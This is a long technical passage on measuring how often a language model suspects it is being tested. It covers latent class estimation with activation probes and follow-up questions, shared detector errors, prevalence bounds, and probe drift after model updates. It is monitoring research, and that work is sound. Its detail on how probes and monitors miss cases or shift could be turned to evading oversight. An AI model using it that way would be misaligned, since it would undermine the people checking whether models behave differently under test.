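The probe flags 28.6% of the tests and 2.0% of the ordinary transcripts, while the question flags 35.0% and 6.09%. T₁ is the prevalence in tests, and T₂ is the prevalence in ordinary traffic.

1. Compare the flag rates. If a detector has the same error rates in both populations, its two flag rates differ by J × (T₁ − T₂). The difference is 26.6 percentage points for the probe and 28.91 for the question.
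2. Measure agreement beyond chance, which is the share that both detectors flag minus the product of their flag rates. This is 22.43% − 28.6% × 35.0% = 12.42% for tests and 0.86% − 2.0% × 6.09% = 0.74% for ordinary traffic. If the detectors' errors are independent, it equals the product of their J values times T(1 − T).
3. Divide both agreement figures by the product of the two differences from step 1, which is 7.69%. The J values cancel, leaving T₁(1 − T₁) ÷ (T₁ − T₂)² = 1.615 and T₂(1 − T₂) ÷ (T₁ − T₂)² = 0.096.
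4. Solve these two equations. The prevalence is 40% in tests and 1.45% in ordinary traffic. Putting these values back into step 1 gives a J of 0.69 for the probe and 0.75 for the question. The flag rates then give sensitivities of 70% and 80%, and false-positive rates of 1% and 5%.

The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which 60% of the tests and 98.55% of the ordinary transcripts are in the state and both detectors flag non-cases more often than cases. The analyst excludes it by assuming that J is positive, which can be true of even very poor detectors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies latent class analysis to repeated judgements by one model, describes a small model that wrongly accepted 78.6% of negative items but still had a positive J because it accepted 87.8% of positive ones.

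The estimate of 1.45% has a margin of about ±0.3 percentage points from sampling error. With 500 known non-cases, the Rogan-Gladen margin was ±1.3 points. The new estimate appears more precise and needs no labels, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions.

### Different prevalences, equal error rates

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions of the Hui-Walter design: the two populations have different prevalences, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests' errors are independent given an animal's true status.

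If the prevalences are equal, the differences in step 1 are zero and step 3 divides by zero. Similar prevalences make the estimates unreliable. If the comparison group were another 10,000 ordinary transcripts with a prevalence of 3%, instead of tests, the question's flag rates would differ by about 1.2 points, with a margin of error of 0.7 points, and every later step would magnify that error.

Tests and ordinary traffic probably differ enough in prevalence for the Hui-Walter method, but the detectors' error rates may also differ between them. Suppose the model's suspicion is obvious in tests and faint in ordinary traffic, so that both detectors are only half as sensitive in ordinary traffic. The Hui-Walter estimate for ordinary traffic would then be 0.33% instead of 1.45%, because the share of cases that both detectors flag would fall from 56% to 14%. Correcting only the probe's count, using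 its error rates from tests, would give about 0.7%, which is also too low but closer.

Populations with very different prevalences tend to differ in other ways too. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of brucellosis in Tanzanian livestock, compared pastoralist communities, where the disease is more common, with other livestock keepers. It justified assuming equal error rates in both groups by noting that the animals were largely of the same breeds and the laboratories followed common protocols. Benchmark questions and real chats are not similar in this way. A better comparison would use tasks of the same kind and length, some with obvious signs of a test and others without.

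### How shared errors mislead

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. It requires that a flag from one detector doesn't help predict a flag from the other, either among transcripts in the state or among those not in it.

The table shows the worked example when the detectors keep their true error rates but share some errors. With shared false alarms, both detectors flag the same 0.5% of non-cases, compared with 0.05% if their errors were independent. With shared misses, both miss the same 15% of cases, compared with 6% under independence.

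| | True value | Estimate with shared false alarms | Estimate with shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, ordinary traffic | 1.45% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Prevalence, tests | 40% | 40.5% | 34% |
| Probe's sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 82% |
| Probe's false-positive rate | 1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Question's sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| Question's false-positive rate | 5% | 4.3% | 5% |

When both detectors raise a false alarm on the same transcript, their agreement counts as evidence of a real case, which raises the estimated prevalence and makes the false-positive rates look lower than they are. When both miss a real case, it looks like a non-case, so the estimated prevalence falls and both detectors seem more sensitive than they are. Either way, the model fits the counts perfectly because it has as many unknowns as independent counts, so the analyst can't detect these errors from the data.

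Two probes trained on the same activations and labels will share many errors. For example, a homework question that resembles a benchmark item may raise both scores. In the extreme case, the second probe is a copy of the first. The two never disagree, so we would conclude from the analysis that both are perfect and that the prevalence is the share they flag.

Different kinds of evidence may share fewer errors. Besides the follow-up question, researchers could use the model's written reasoning or a habit such as the type hints described earlier. But all of these are likely to detect a strong suspicion of being tested and miss a faint one, so they would still miss many of the same cases. Surface features can also cause shared false alarms. For example, a rigid layout might trigger the probe and also lead the model to answer "yes" when asked about a test, even if it had not considered the possibility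 while working.

Using several AI models to read the transcripts doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate. Each pair had been labelled by 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. By a standard formula for correlated data, the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Neither accuracy-weighted voting nor the Dawid-Skene method, a form of latent class analysis for combining raters, closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

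### The follow-up question as a detector

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a tool for measuring how well models recognise tests when asked. The tool shows a model a transcript and asks up to five closed questions, such as whether the interaction came from a benchmark or from real use. The score is the share of questions that the model answers with "evaluation". The collection has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use.

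Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The best wording depended on the model. In one comparison of six models, none of the 20 candidate questions was in the final set for all six. Using a fixed set from earlier work lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues therefore choose questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts.

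These AUROCs measure how well a model can tell where a transcript came from, not whether it suspected a test while working on the task. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. A model that recognises a test only when asked is a false positive in a count of spontaneous suspicion.

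The question may itself make the model more likely to say "evaluation". That increases the number of flags at a fixed threshold, though it doesn't affect AUROC if it raises all scores equally. Latent class analysis can allow for the extra false alarms if they are equally common in both populations and unrelated to the probe's errors. The model's answers also have to be honest, and Li and colleagues say neither they nor earlier researchers have tested this.

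Small changes in the question can produce very different answers. When asked about the likely motivation for an interaction, GPT-5.4 answered "evaluation" for at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks, one of coding tasks and one of professional work. When asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it gave that answer for more than 89%. The model may have recognised a benchmark but also seen a practical task in it. Because the answers differ so much, the two questions can't be used interchangeably to measure a single state.

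Scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge how test-like ordinary coding transcripts were, using transcripts written by each of the six. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. The effect remained even when the judge model regenerated as many as the last nine messages. If an analyst's test transcripts come from one model and the ordinary ones from several, the question will probably have different error rates in the two populations, which violates the Hui-Walter assumption. Li and colleagues recommend using ordinary transcripts from the judge's own model family.

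### Criticism from epidemiology

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, checked the method on 666 people who had taken three hearing tests and an error-free assessment. They made their estimates from the three tests alone, assuming the tests' errors were independent, and then compared those estimates with the error-free results.

| | Latent class estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
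| Prevalence of hearing impairment | 54% | 42% |
| Sensitivity of the three tests | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
| False-positive rate of the three tests | 13%, 13%, 31% | 40%, 36%, 54% |

The tests shared errors, so they looked much more accurate than they were. Among people who were positive on all three, the model's estimated chance of impairment was 99%, but only 63% were impaired. Among those negative on all three, the estimate was 1%, but 23% were impaired.

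Pepe and Janes also worked out where the prevalence estimate comes from. It depends on a single quantity, V, which is the three-way agreement among the tests divided by the square root of the product of the three pairwise agreements, all measured beyond chance:

V = (1 − 2T) ÷ √[T(1 − T)]

V is zero when half the people have the condition, and large when few do. In the hearing data it was −0.145, which gives an estimated prevalence of 54%. The formula doesn't directly use the share of people positive on each test, so a small amount of unexplained agreement between tests can change the estimate a lot.

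With three tests in one population, the data can't show whether the tests' errors are independent. With more tests, models with different patterns of shared errors can be fitted, but several may fit about equally well. According to Pepe and Janes, *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) fitted different models of this kind to the same data and got widely varying estimates of test accuracy. In an example from Lewis and Torgerson, with three tests on 200 subjects, the estimated prevalence was 18.3% assuming all errors were independent and 36.2% assuming two of the tests could share errors among diseased subjects.

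Another objection is that the two classes may not mean what the analyst takes them to mean. The analysis finds the division of transcripts that best explains the agreement between detectors, and the analyst then labels one side "suspects a test". If both detectors respond mainly to lettered answer options, that class may instead be "looks like a benchmark question". Pepe and Janes argue that without a separate definition of the condition, the accuracy estimates aren't well defined either.

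### Priors, modelled dependence and a few labels

One response is to add outside knowledge about the error rates through priors, as in the Bayesian analysis of a single probe. This makes it possible to use two tests in a single population. Diarra, Wimba and colleagues (2023) did this in *Estimating the number of probable new SARS-CoV-2 infections among tested subjects* for 933 people in South Kivu, Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each person had a PCR test, which detects the virus itself, and an antibody test. The researchers assumed that PCR gives no false positives and took priors for the other error rates from earlier studies. They estimated that 58% of the people had recently been infected, although only 23% tested positive by PCR.

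The priors raised this figure by about six points, even though they fitted the data badly. If PCR has no false positives, all 218 people who tested positive on it were infected. Of these, 188 also tested positive for the antibody, so the antibody test's sensitivity should be about 86% if the two tests' errors are independent. The prior had put it between 24% and 44%, and the final estimate of sensitivity was 72%. With a false-positive rate of 3% for the antibody test, the counts alone imply that about 52% were infected.

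Diarra and colleagues argue that the two tests are independent because they rely on different biological mechanisms. That makes shared false alarms less likely, but the results may still be correlated among infected people, because PCR becomes less sensitive late in an infection, when antibodies are more common. Similarly, a probe and a behavioural test may work in different ways but both depend on how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

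Another option is to model the shared errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated data in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. When they specified which pairs of tests shared errors, the estimates were generally much less biased than those that assumed independence. Identifying the pairs from the data was harder. In the most complex setting, where four of five tests shared errors among both diseased and healthy people, the model found the true pairs only 13% to 15% of the time with 2,000 subjects.

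Poor fit is not a reliable sign of bias either. In data modelled on a study of HIV tests, Okkaoglu and colleagues found that the independence model fitted badly but still gave unbiased estimates. Researchers therefore can't rely on fit to identify which detectors share errors, and need to know how the detectors work.

Even a few good labels can expose a serious failure. In the worked example with shared false alarms, both detectors flag about 130 ordinary transcripts. The fitted model implies that 99% of these are in the state, but the true share is 62%. If researchers could label 20 of them, they would expect to find about eight that are not in the state, where the model predicts almost none. A gap that large would be visible even if some labels were wrong. Researchers can also do something that should make the state more or less common and check whether the estimate moves as expected.

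### Reporting a range

Sometimes the analyst can defend only rough limits on the detectors' error rates. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show how much can be learned about prevalence in that case if the detectors' errors may be related in any way. With no limits on the error rates, any prevalence from 0% to 100% would fit the data, because the detectors might flag cases and non-cases equally often. Assuming only that they flag cases at least as often as non-cases doesn't help, because equal rates are still possible.

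Limits on the error rates do narrow the range. If A is the apparent prevalence, s the lowest plausible sensitivity and f the highest plausible false-positive rate, then

(A − f) ÷ (1 − f) ≤ true prevalence ≤ A ÷ s

The lower end assumes as many false alarms as possible and no misses, and the upper end assumes the reverse. A lower end below zero becomes zero, and an upper end above 100% becomes 100%.

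In the running example, the probe flags 2% of transcripts. If its sensitivity is at least 50% and its false-positive rate is at most 1.5%, the prevalence is between 0.5% and 4%. Allowing for sampling error in the 2% widens this range to between 0.2% and 4.5%. If the analyst can also argue that the sensitivity is at most 90% and the false-positive rate is at least 0.5%, putting the extreme values into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a range of 0.6% to 3.0% before sampling error.

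A range of this kind contains every prevalence consistent with the stated limits, and its midpoint is not a best estimate. More transcripts from the same source would reduce only the part of the range's width that comes from sampling error.

Researchers can still use agreement between detectors to set a lower limit on prevalence without assuming that the detectors are independent. In the worked example, both detectors flagged 86 ordinary transcripts. If researchers can defend the claim that at least half of these are in the state, they can conclude that the prevalence is at least 0.43%. Recording which detectors agreed also helps. When Chen, Rambachan and Tamer applied three AI models to toxic text, using each model's own accuracy limits made the range about half as wide as using only the number of positive votes.

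*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar policy for AI judges that assess software agents. Analysts should correct a judge's count only if the validation data cover the kind of transcripts in question and the judge is informative. Otherwise they should report a set of possible values.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on error rates to improve a single estimate. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, combines a small set of responses labelled by people with a much larger set graded only by an AI judge. It finds the prevalence, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make both sets of data most probable, while keeping the error rates within 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled responses. If the judge raised 5 false alarms in 500 non-cases, for example, the false-positive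 rate would have to be between 0.7% and 1.8%.

On data about toxic comments and unsafe responses, this method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

The method reduces variance but adds some bias, so limits that exclude the true error rates can make the prevalence estimate worse. Shen and colleagues found that fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values creates a bias that doesn't shrink as the data grow. When the state is rare, this bias comes mostly from error in the false-positive rate, as with the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

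Constrained maximum likelihood still needs some trustworthy labels to give a single estimate. With only the probe's count and limits on its error rates from other sources, every allowed combination of prevalence and error rates that produces a 2% flag rate would fit the count equally well. The result would again be a range of prevalences, from 0.6% to 3.0% under the tighter limits above.

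## Comparing rates across models, updates and time

Analysts who don't trust a probe's estimate of how often a state occurs may still use it to judge whether the state has become more common over time or is more common in one model than in another. This works if the probe has the same error rates in both models or at both times. If it doesn't, the comparison can be more misleading than either estimate alone.

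### Equal and unequal error rates

Call the apparent prevalences of two groups A₁ and A₂, and the true prevalences T₁ and T₂. With equal error rates, subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes the false-positive rate:

A₂ − A₁ = J × (T₂ − T₁)

The difference in flag rates then has the right sign but is too small. If the true prevalence in the running example doubled from 1.45% to 2.9%, the probe's flag rate would rise from 2% to 3%. Dividing this one-point rise by J (0.69) gives the true increase of 1.45 points.

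The ratio of the flag rates is 1.5, but the true ratio is 2. False alarms add about one percentage point to both flag rates, which pulls their ratio towards 1. Only a probe with no false alarms gives the right ratio without correction.

When the error rates are equal, the difference in prevalence can also be estimated more precisely than either prevalence. With 10,000 transcripts in each group and a validation set of 200 cases and 500 non-cases, the margin of error on the increase is about 0.6 points. The margin on the original prevalence was 1.3 points, mostly because of uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which cancels out when one prevalence is subtracted from the other.

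If the groups have different sensitivities (S₁ and S₂) and false-positive rates (F₁ and F₂), the difference has two more terms:

A₂ − A₁ = J₁ × (T₂ − T₁) + (F₂ − F₁) × (1 − T₂) + (S₂ − S₁) × T₂

Only the first term reflects a real difference in prevalence. When the state is rare, 1 − T₂ is close to one, so a change in the false-positive rate changes the flagged share of transcripts by almost the same amount. Raising that rate from 1% to 2% adds about as many flags as doubling the prevalence. A drop in the false-positive rate can hide a real increase in prevalence. If the prevalence doubled to 2.9% while the false-positive rate fell from 1% to zero, the probe would still flag 2.0% of transcripts.

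An analyst who reports a rise in flags from 2% to 3% as a real increase in the hidden state needs evidence that the false-positive rate changed by much less than one percentage point. The false-positive rate may not be this stable even when the models are similar. In Fiedler's comparison of two small models, the same AI judge had a much higher J on one model's biology answers than on the other's.

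### What updates do to fixed probes

Companies often keep using an old probe after changing the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. With different layers and training samples, this gave 2,520 combinations. Duan counted an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 as big.

Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to reduce the resources needed to run it, caused big drops in 1.9% of combinations. Fine-tuning with small add-on matrices, a common way to adapt a model, caused them in 43% to 54%. The results varied widely between probes. This table combines all the updates.

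| What the probe detected | Big AUROC drops | Median change in AUROC | Median change in sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe requests among similar safe ones | 7.9% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

The high-stakes probe had a small median fall in AUROC but a large median fall in sensitivity at a strict threshold. Strict thresholds are usually best for counting rare states, so the fall in AUROC would understate the damage to such a count.

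Probes can fail quickly when a model continues training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, although the activations still contained the information. At chance, J is zero, so the count can't be corrected.

Sparse features have a related problem. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, argues that a dictionary built for a base model remains relevant after fine-tuning, but that the distribution of feature activations changes. A feature labelled "this is a test" could therefore become active more often because its baseline has shifted, even if the state it is meant to detect is no more common than before.

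### A stable AUROC can hide a large change

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful requests and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold and measured error rates directly. In their main set of 18 test cases from 16 public updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one.

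No AUROC in the main set changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows four of the cases. The later false-positive rates are approximate except in the first row.

| Update | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 1% to 3.2% | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
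| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | 1% to 1.06% | 83.1% to 83.5% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 1% to 0.06% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more scores reach a fixed threshold. If the scores of non-cases follow a bell curve, raising them by 1.3 standard deviations would increase the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread of benign scores explained most of the change in the false-positive rate. A model using only those two quantities reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer.

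Suppose the largest change occurred in the running example, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 15.12% while true prevalence stayed at 1.45% and sensitivity at 70%. The probe would then flag 15.9% of transcripts instead of 2%. An analyst who corrected that figure with the old 1% false-positive rate would estimate prevalence at (15.9% − 1%) ÷ 0.69, or 21.6%, about 15 times the true value.

Keeping the sensitivity at 70% is a simplification, since sensitivity roughly doubled in the real Mistral case. The simplification makes little difference when the state is rare. If all the scores in the running example followed bell curves and rose together, the sensitivity would reach about 97%, and the probe would flag 16.3% instead of 15.9%.

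Correcting with the new error rates would remove the bias, but the estimate would be very imprecise, with a margin of error of about 5.8 percentage points if 500 non-cases were freshly scored. The analyst would also need a stricter threshold to get a useful estimate.

The last row of the table has the opposite problem. If an update halved the running example's sensitivity to 35% and cut its false-positive rate to 0.06%, the probe would flag about 0.6% of transcripts, and the old correction would give a prevalence of −0.6%, which is obviously wrong. But for a state with a true prevalence of 40%, the same correction would give 19%, which would look like a real fall.

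Shire and Kim treat a false-positive rate as damaged only if it at least doubles or halves. This standard is reasonable for an alarm system but too loose for estimating prevalence. For example, they class the base-to-instruct update of Qwen2.5-7B as undamaged, although the false-positive rate rose by a factor of about 1.6. The same rise in the running example would increase the corrected estimate from 1.45% to 2.3%.

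How often large changes occur in practice is still uncertain. In the first group, which mostly compared base models with their instruct versions, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second group, which mostly covered updates to models that already had some instruction training, it doubled or halved in only three of nine. But prompt formatting also differed between the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

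The purpose of the training may matter too. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model, safety data moved the false-positive rate much further from its target than general instruction data did. With the safety dataset that had no known overlap with their test prompts, the error on a logarithmic scale was 5.5 to 5.8 times as large as with the general data. They did only one training run per dataset. If this pattern holds more widely, training that targets a model's behaviour in tests could disturb an evaluation-awareness probe more than other updates do.

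### Warning signs that miss drift

Monitoring a probe's confidence can miss such changes, so it may not replace measuring error rates again. In simulations described in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, small random changes to a safety classifier's inputs reduced its AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, and it was highly confident in 72% of its mistakes.

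Comparing two models' activations doesn't reliably show whether a probe will perform equally well on both. On one common measure of similarity, where 1 means a perfect match, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled between them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that updates rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, and that the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

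Tsatsos also concluded that probes trained on a base model could be reused on its successors, because AUROC changed little. At their default threshold, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on versions trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. The probes could still rank prompts on the new models, but their old false-positive rates no longer applied.

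A direct check works much better. Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the new model and estimated the false-positive rate from the mean and spread of their scores. Across many layers, this detected 92% of cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC. It gave a false warning in about 10% of the other cases.

### What each repair restores

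Researchers have tried several ways to repair a probe after a model update. The methods differ in what they require and in which measure of accuracy they restore.

| Repair | What it needs | What it has restored | What an analyst must still measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Benign prompts scored on the new model | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
| Realign the activations | The same unlabelled prompts run through both models | AUROC | Both error rates |
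| Retrain the probe | Labelled cases and non-cases on the new model | Most of the lost AUROC | Both error rates, on fresh examples |

To reset the threshold, Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored benign prompts on the new model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. In all nine cases in their first group, this returned the average false-positive rate on other benign prompts to within about 2% of its target. Sensitivity did not always return to its old value. With the new threshold, it fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% on another after the Mistral base-to-instruct update.

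Suppose an analyst reset the threshold in the second case but kept using the old sensitivity. If the true prevalence were 40%, the corrected estimate would be 35%. The same mistake would reduce an estimate of 1.45% to about 1.3%, a difference that sampling error would normally hide.

Choosing the new threshold from ordinary traffic is more dangerous. An analyst might set it so that the probe flags the same share of transcripts as before, assuming that the prevalence hasn't changed. The flagged share would then stay at 2% even if the prevalence had changed. In Shire and Kim's tests of a similar method, when the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the method raised the threshold, which reduced sensitivity to between 20% and 32%.

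Realignment instead changes the activations that the probe reads. Researchers run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. Duan reports that, in a follow-up test, this repaired all 111 combinations that needed it. Dingeto found that such a map restored the probe's performance in all nine cases tested, while rotation alone undid only about half of the drift.

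Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. Meeting this criterion shows that the old probe can rank transcripts again, but it doesn't measure the probe's error rates at the old threshold. Shire and Kim checked the false-positive rate after realignment with two types of map. The rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one type, and in 13 of 27 with the other, which allowed only rotations and reflections. An analyst who realigns a probe should therefore measure its false-positive rate again, and probably reset the threshold.

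Retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 combinations that Duan checked. But a retrained probe may respond to different cues, so its error rates need to be measured on a new validation set. Reusing the original training prompts avoids one source of difference between the probes, because a probe partly detects the wording of the prompts used to train it.

To measure the probe's sensitivity, or the share of real cases it catches, researchers need examples in which they have good reason to think the new model is in the state. Neither repair that avoids labels can replace these examples. Benign prompts show only how often the probe raises false alarms, and paired activations show only how the model's internal coordinates moved.

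### Building a bridge between versions

A bridging set is a fixed collection of transcripts that researchers score on both the old and the new version of a model. It lets them measure how the update changed the probe's errors, separately from any change in what users are doing. A workable procedure is as follows:

1. Before the update, save the full text of known cases and non-cases that resemble the transcripts in the count. Saved scores or activations aren't enough, because the new model has to process the text.
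2. Run the set through both versions with the same probe, threshold and scoring rule. Use the prompt format that each version has in practice, and record any change in it.
3. Check that the reference labels still hold for the new version.
4. If the probe needs repair, use one part of the set for that and measure both error rates on the other part.
5. Run both versions on the same sample of current inputs for a while. Correct each version's count with its own error rates.
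6. Publish both corrected series, with their intervals, and mark where the model changed.

Using the same transcripts for both versions of a model makes a change in the probe's error rates easier to detect. Suppose the probe flags 30 of 3,000 non-cases on the old version and 45 on the new one, with 25 flagged both times. The false-positive rate has risen by 0.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points because the two sets of flags largely overlap. With 3,000 different non-cases for each version, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and the analyst couldn't rule out chance.

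The bridging set should include non-cases that resemble cases, since an update can affect them differently. At one layer, the probe flagged 5.3% of safe prompts with alarming words in the base Mistral model and 48.0% after the update to the instruct model.

Step 3 is easy for harmful requests, because a request for help with a crime is harmful whichever model receives it, but it is much harder for an internal state. A transcript that the old model treated as ordinary use might make the new model suspect a test. More flags on the stored non-cases could mean that the probe has become less accurate or that the new model suspects tests more often. Researchers need separate evidence about the new version, such as a behavioural test, to tell the two apart. If they can't get it, they should report a range that allows for both explanations.

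A stored transcript also contains the old model's responses, and the new model's activations may differ between reading those and writing its own. Researchers can check this by giving both versions the same user messages and letting each respond.

The table gives an invented example of the two series. On the old version, the probe has the same error rates as in the running example. On the new version, its sensitivity is 75% and its false-positive rate is 1.6%, as estimated from the bridging set.

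| | Old version, flagged | Old version, corrected | New version, flagged | New version, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.0% | 1.45% | | |
| February | 2.1% | 1.59% | | |
| March | 2.0% | 1.45% | 2.7% | 1.50% |
| April | | | 2.8% | 1.63% |

The raw series jumps by 0.7 points in March, but the corrected series changes by only 0.05 points. With only a few hundred non-cases, each corrected figure would have a margin of error of more than a point, so a gap this small could not be distinguished from zero. A bootstrap for the gap should draw the bridging transcripts once in each round and use the same draw for both versions, to account for the errors they share.

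Joining the two series by rescaling the new one to match the old one in March assumes that the update did not change the prevalence, but whether it did is often what people want to know.

### Changed inputs

Error rates can also change when the model stays the same but people use it differently. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, because those prompts generally scored lower. If false alarms were negligible, an analyst who assumed 90% sensitivity on the second dataset would get an estimate between a fifth and two-fifths of the true number.

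Input length can have a similar effect. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a standard attention probe, which learns which tokens to emphasise, missed 88% of attacks in long inputs when trained on short ones. A shift from brief chats to long coding sessions could therefore make a state seem rarer.

Even if error rates are constant within each type of transcript, a change in the mix of types can change the overall error rates. In the earlier example with equal numbers of chats and coding sessions, chats had a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a true prevalence of 0.72%, while coding sessions had a false-positive rate of 1.5% and a true prevalence of 2.19%. If coding sessions grew to 80% of traffic, the probe would flag 2.6% of transcripts instead of 2.0%. Correcting with the old average false-positive rate would give an estimated prevalence of 2.3%, but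 the true prevalence would be 1.9%.

The analyst can correct the rate for each type separately and then combine the results in two ways. Weighting by the current mix gives 1.9%, the prevalence in today's traffic. Weighting by the old mix gives 1.45%, which shows that the model is in the state no more often than before within either type. Publishing both figures shows how much of the increase came from the change in use.

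Rescoring the bridging set won't detect changes in the inputs, because a stored transcript will get essentially the same score every month if the model and probe are unchanged. So the analyst has to add recent transcripts to the validation set, especially when a new product or group of users appears.

### Tests whose accuracy changes over time

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists had to account for changes in test accuracy as laboratories improved their methods. *Towards reduction in bias in epidemic curves due to outcome misclassification* (Burstyn, Goldstein and Gustafson, 2020) analysed daily test results from Alberta and Philadelphia. Its Bayesian model let sensitivity and the prevalence among people tested change over time, but kept the false-positive rate constant.

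The data supported a low false-positive rate, with best estimates of 0.3% in Alberta and 1.6% in Philadelphia. They barely changed the 60% to 90% range that Burstyn and colleagues had initially assumed for sensitivity.

When false positives are rare, an analyst can learn little more from the share of positive tests than the product of prevalence and sensitivity. Collecting more measurements over time doesn't separate the two unless the analyst can make strong assumptions about how each one changes.

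If a test's sensitivity improves during an epidemic, recorded cases rise faster than true cases, and if it worsens, they rise more slowly. Alberta recorded 62 cases for 24 March 2020, and Burstyn and colleagues calculated that the true number among people tested could have been almost 120.

They also note that people tested early in an outbreak tend to be more severely ill than those tested later, so a spectrum effect can develop over time. Similarly, a probe's count could fall if more realistic tests made the model's suspicion fainter but no less frequent.

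Burstyn and colleagues encourage others to try their method, which is cheaper than a laboratory study, but say that validation studies remain the most reliable way to measure a test's accuracy. For a probe, that means labelling new examples at regular intervals. But replacing the error rates completely each month would add noise. With 500 new non-cases a month, uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone would give the running example's estimate a margin of error of more than a percentage point, enough to create false trends. Modelling the error rates as changing gradually, or updating them only after clear evidence of a change, would produce a steadier series.

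### Comparing different models

Rates are harder to compare between unrelated models because their activations have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. Researchers therefore usually train a separate probe for each model, and these probes may differ in accuracy and in what they detect.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a way to use one probe for several models. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations that the same model produces for a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Activations from every model are then described by one number per anchor, so a probe trained on one model can be applied to another. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance that probes had on their own model.

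Performance varied between tasks. When the probes predicted the right answers to general-knowledge questions, average AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.959 on one benchmark and from 0.891 to 0.725 on another. The method makes comparisons more uniform, but the same probe can still have different error rates on each model, so an analyst who uses it to compare prevalences needs to measure those rates for each model.

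Readers can mistake a high AUROC for a high prevalence. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It built a probe at every layer of each model and applied it to the same 400 prompts, labeled as testing or deployment. For each model, the study took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 and plotted that distance against the model's size. The distance tended to increase with size, which the study describes as a power law for evaluation awareness.

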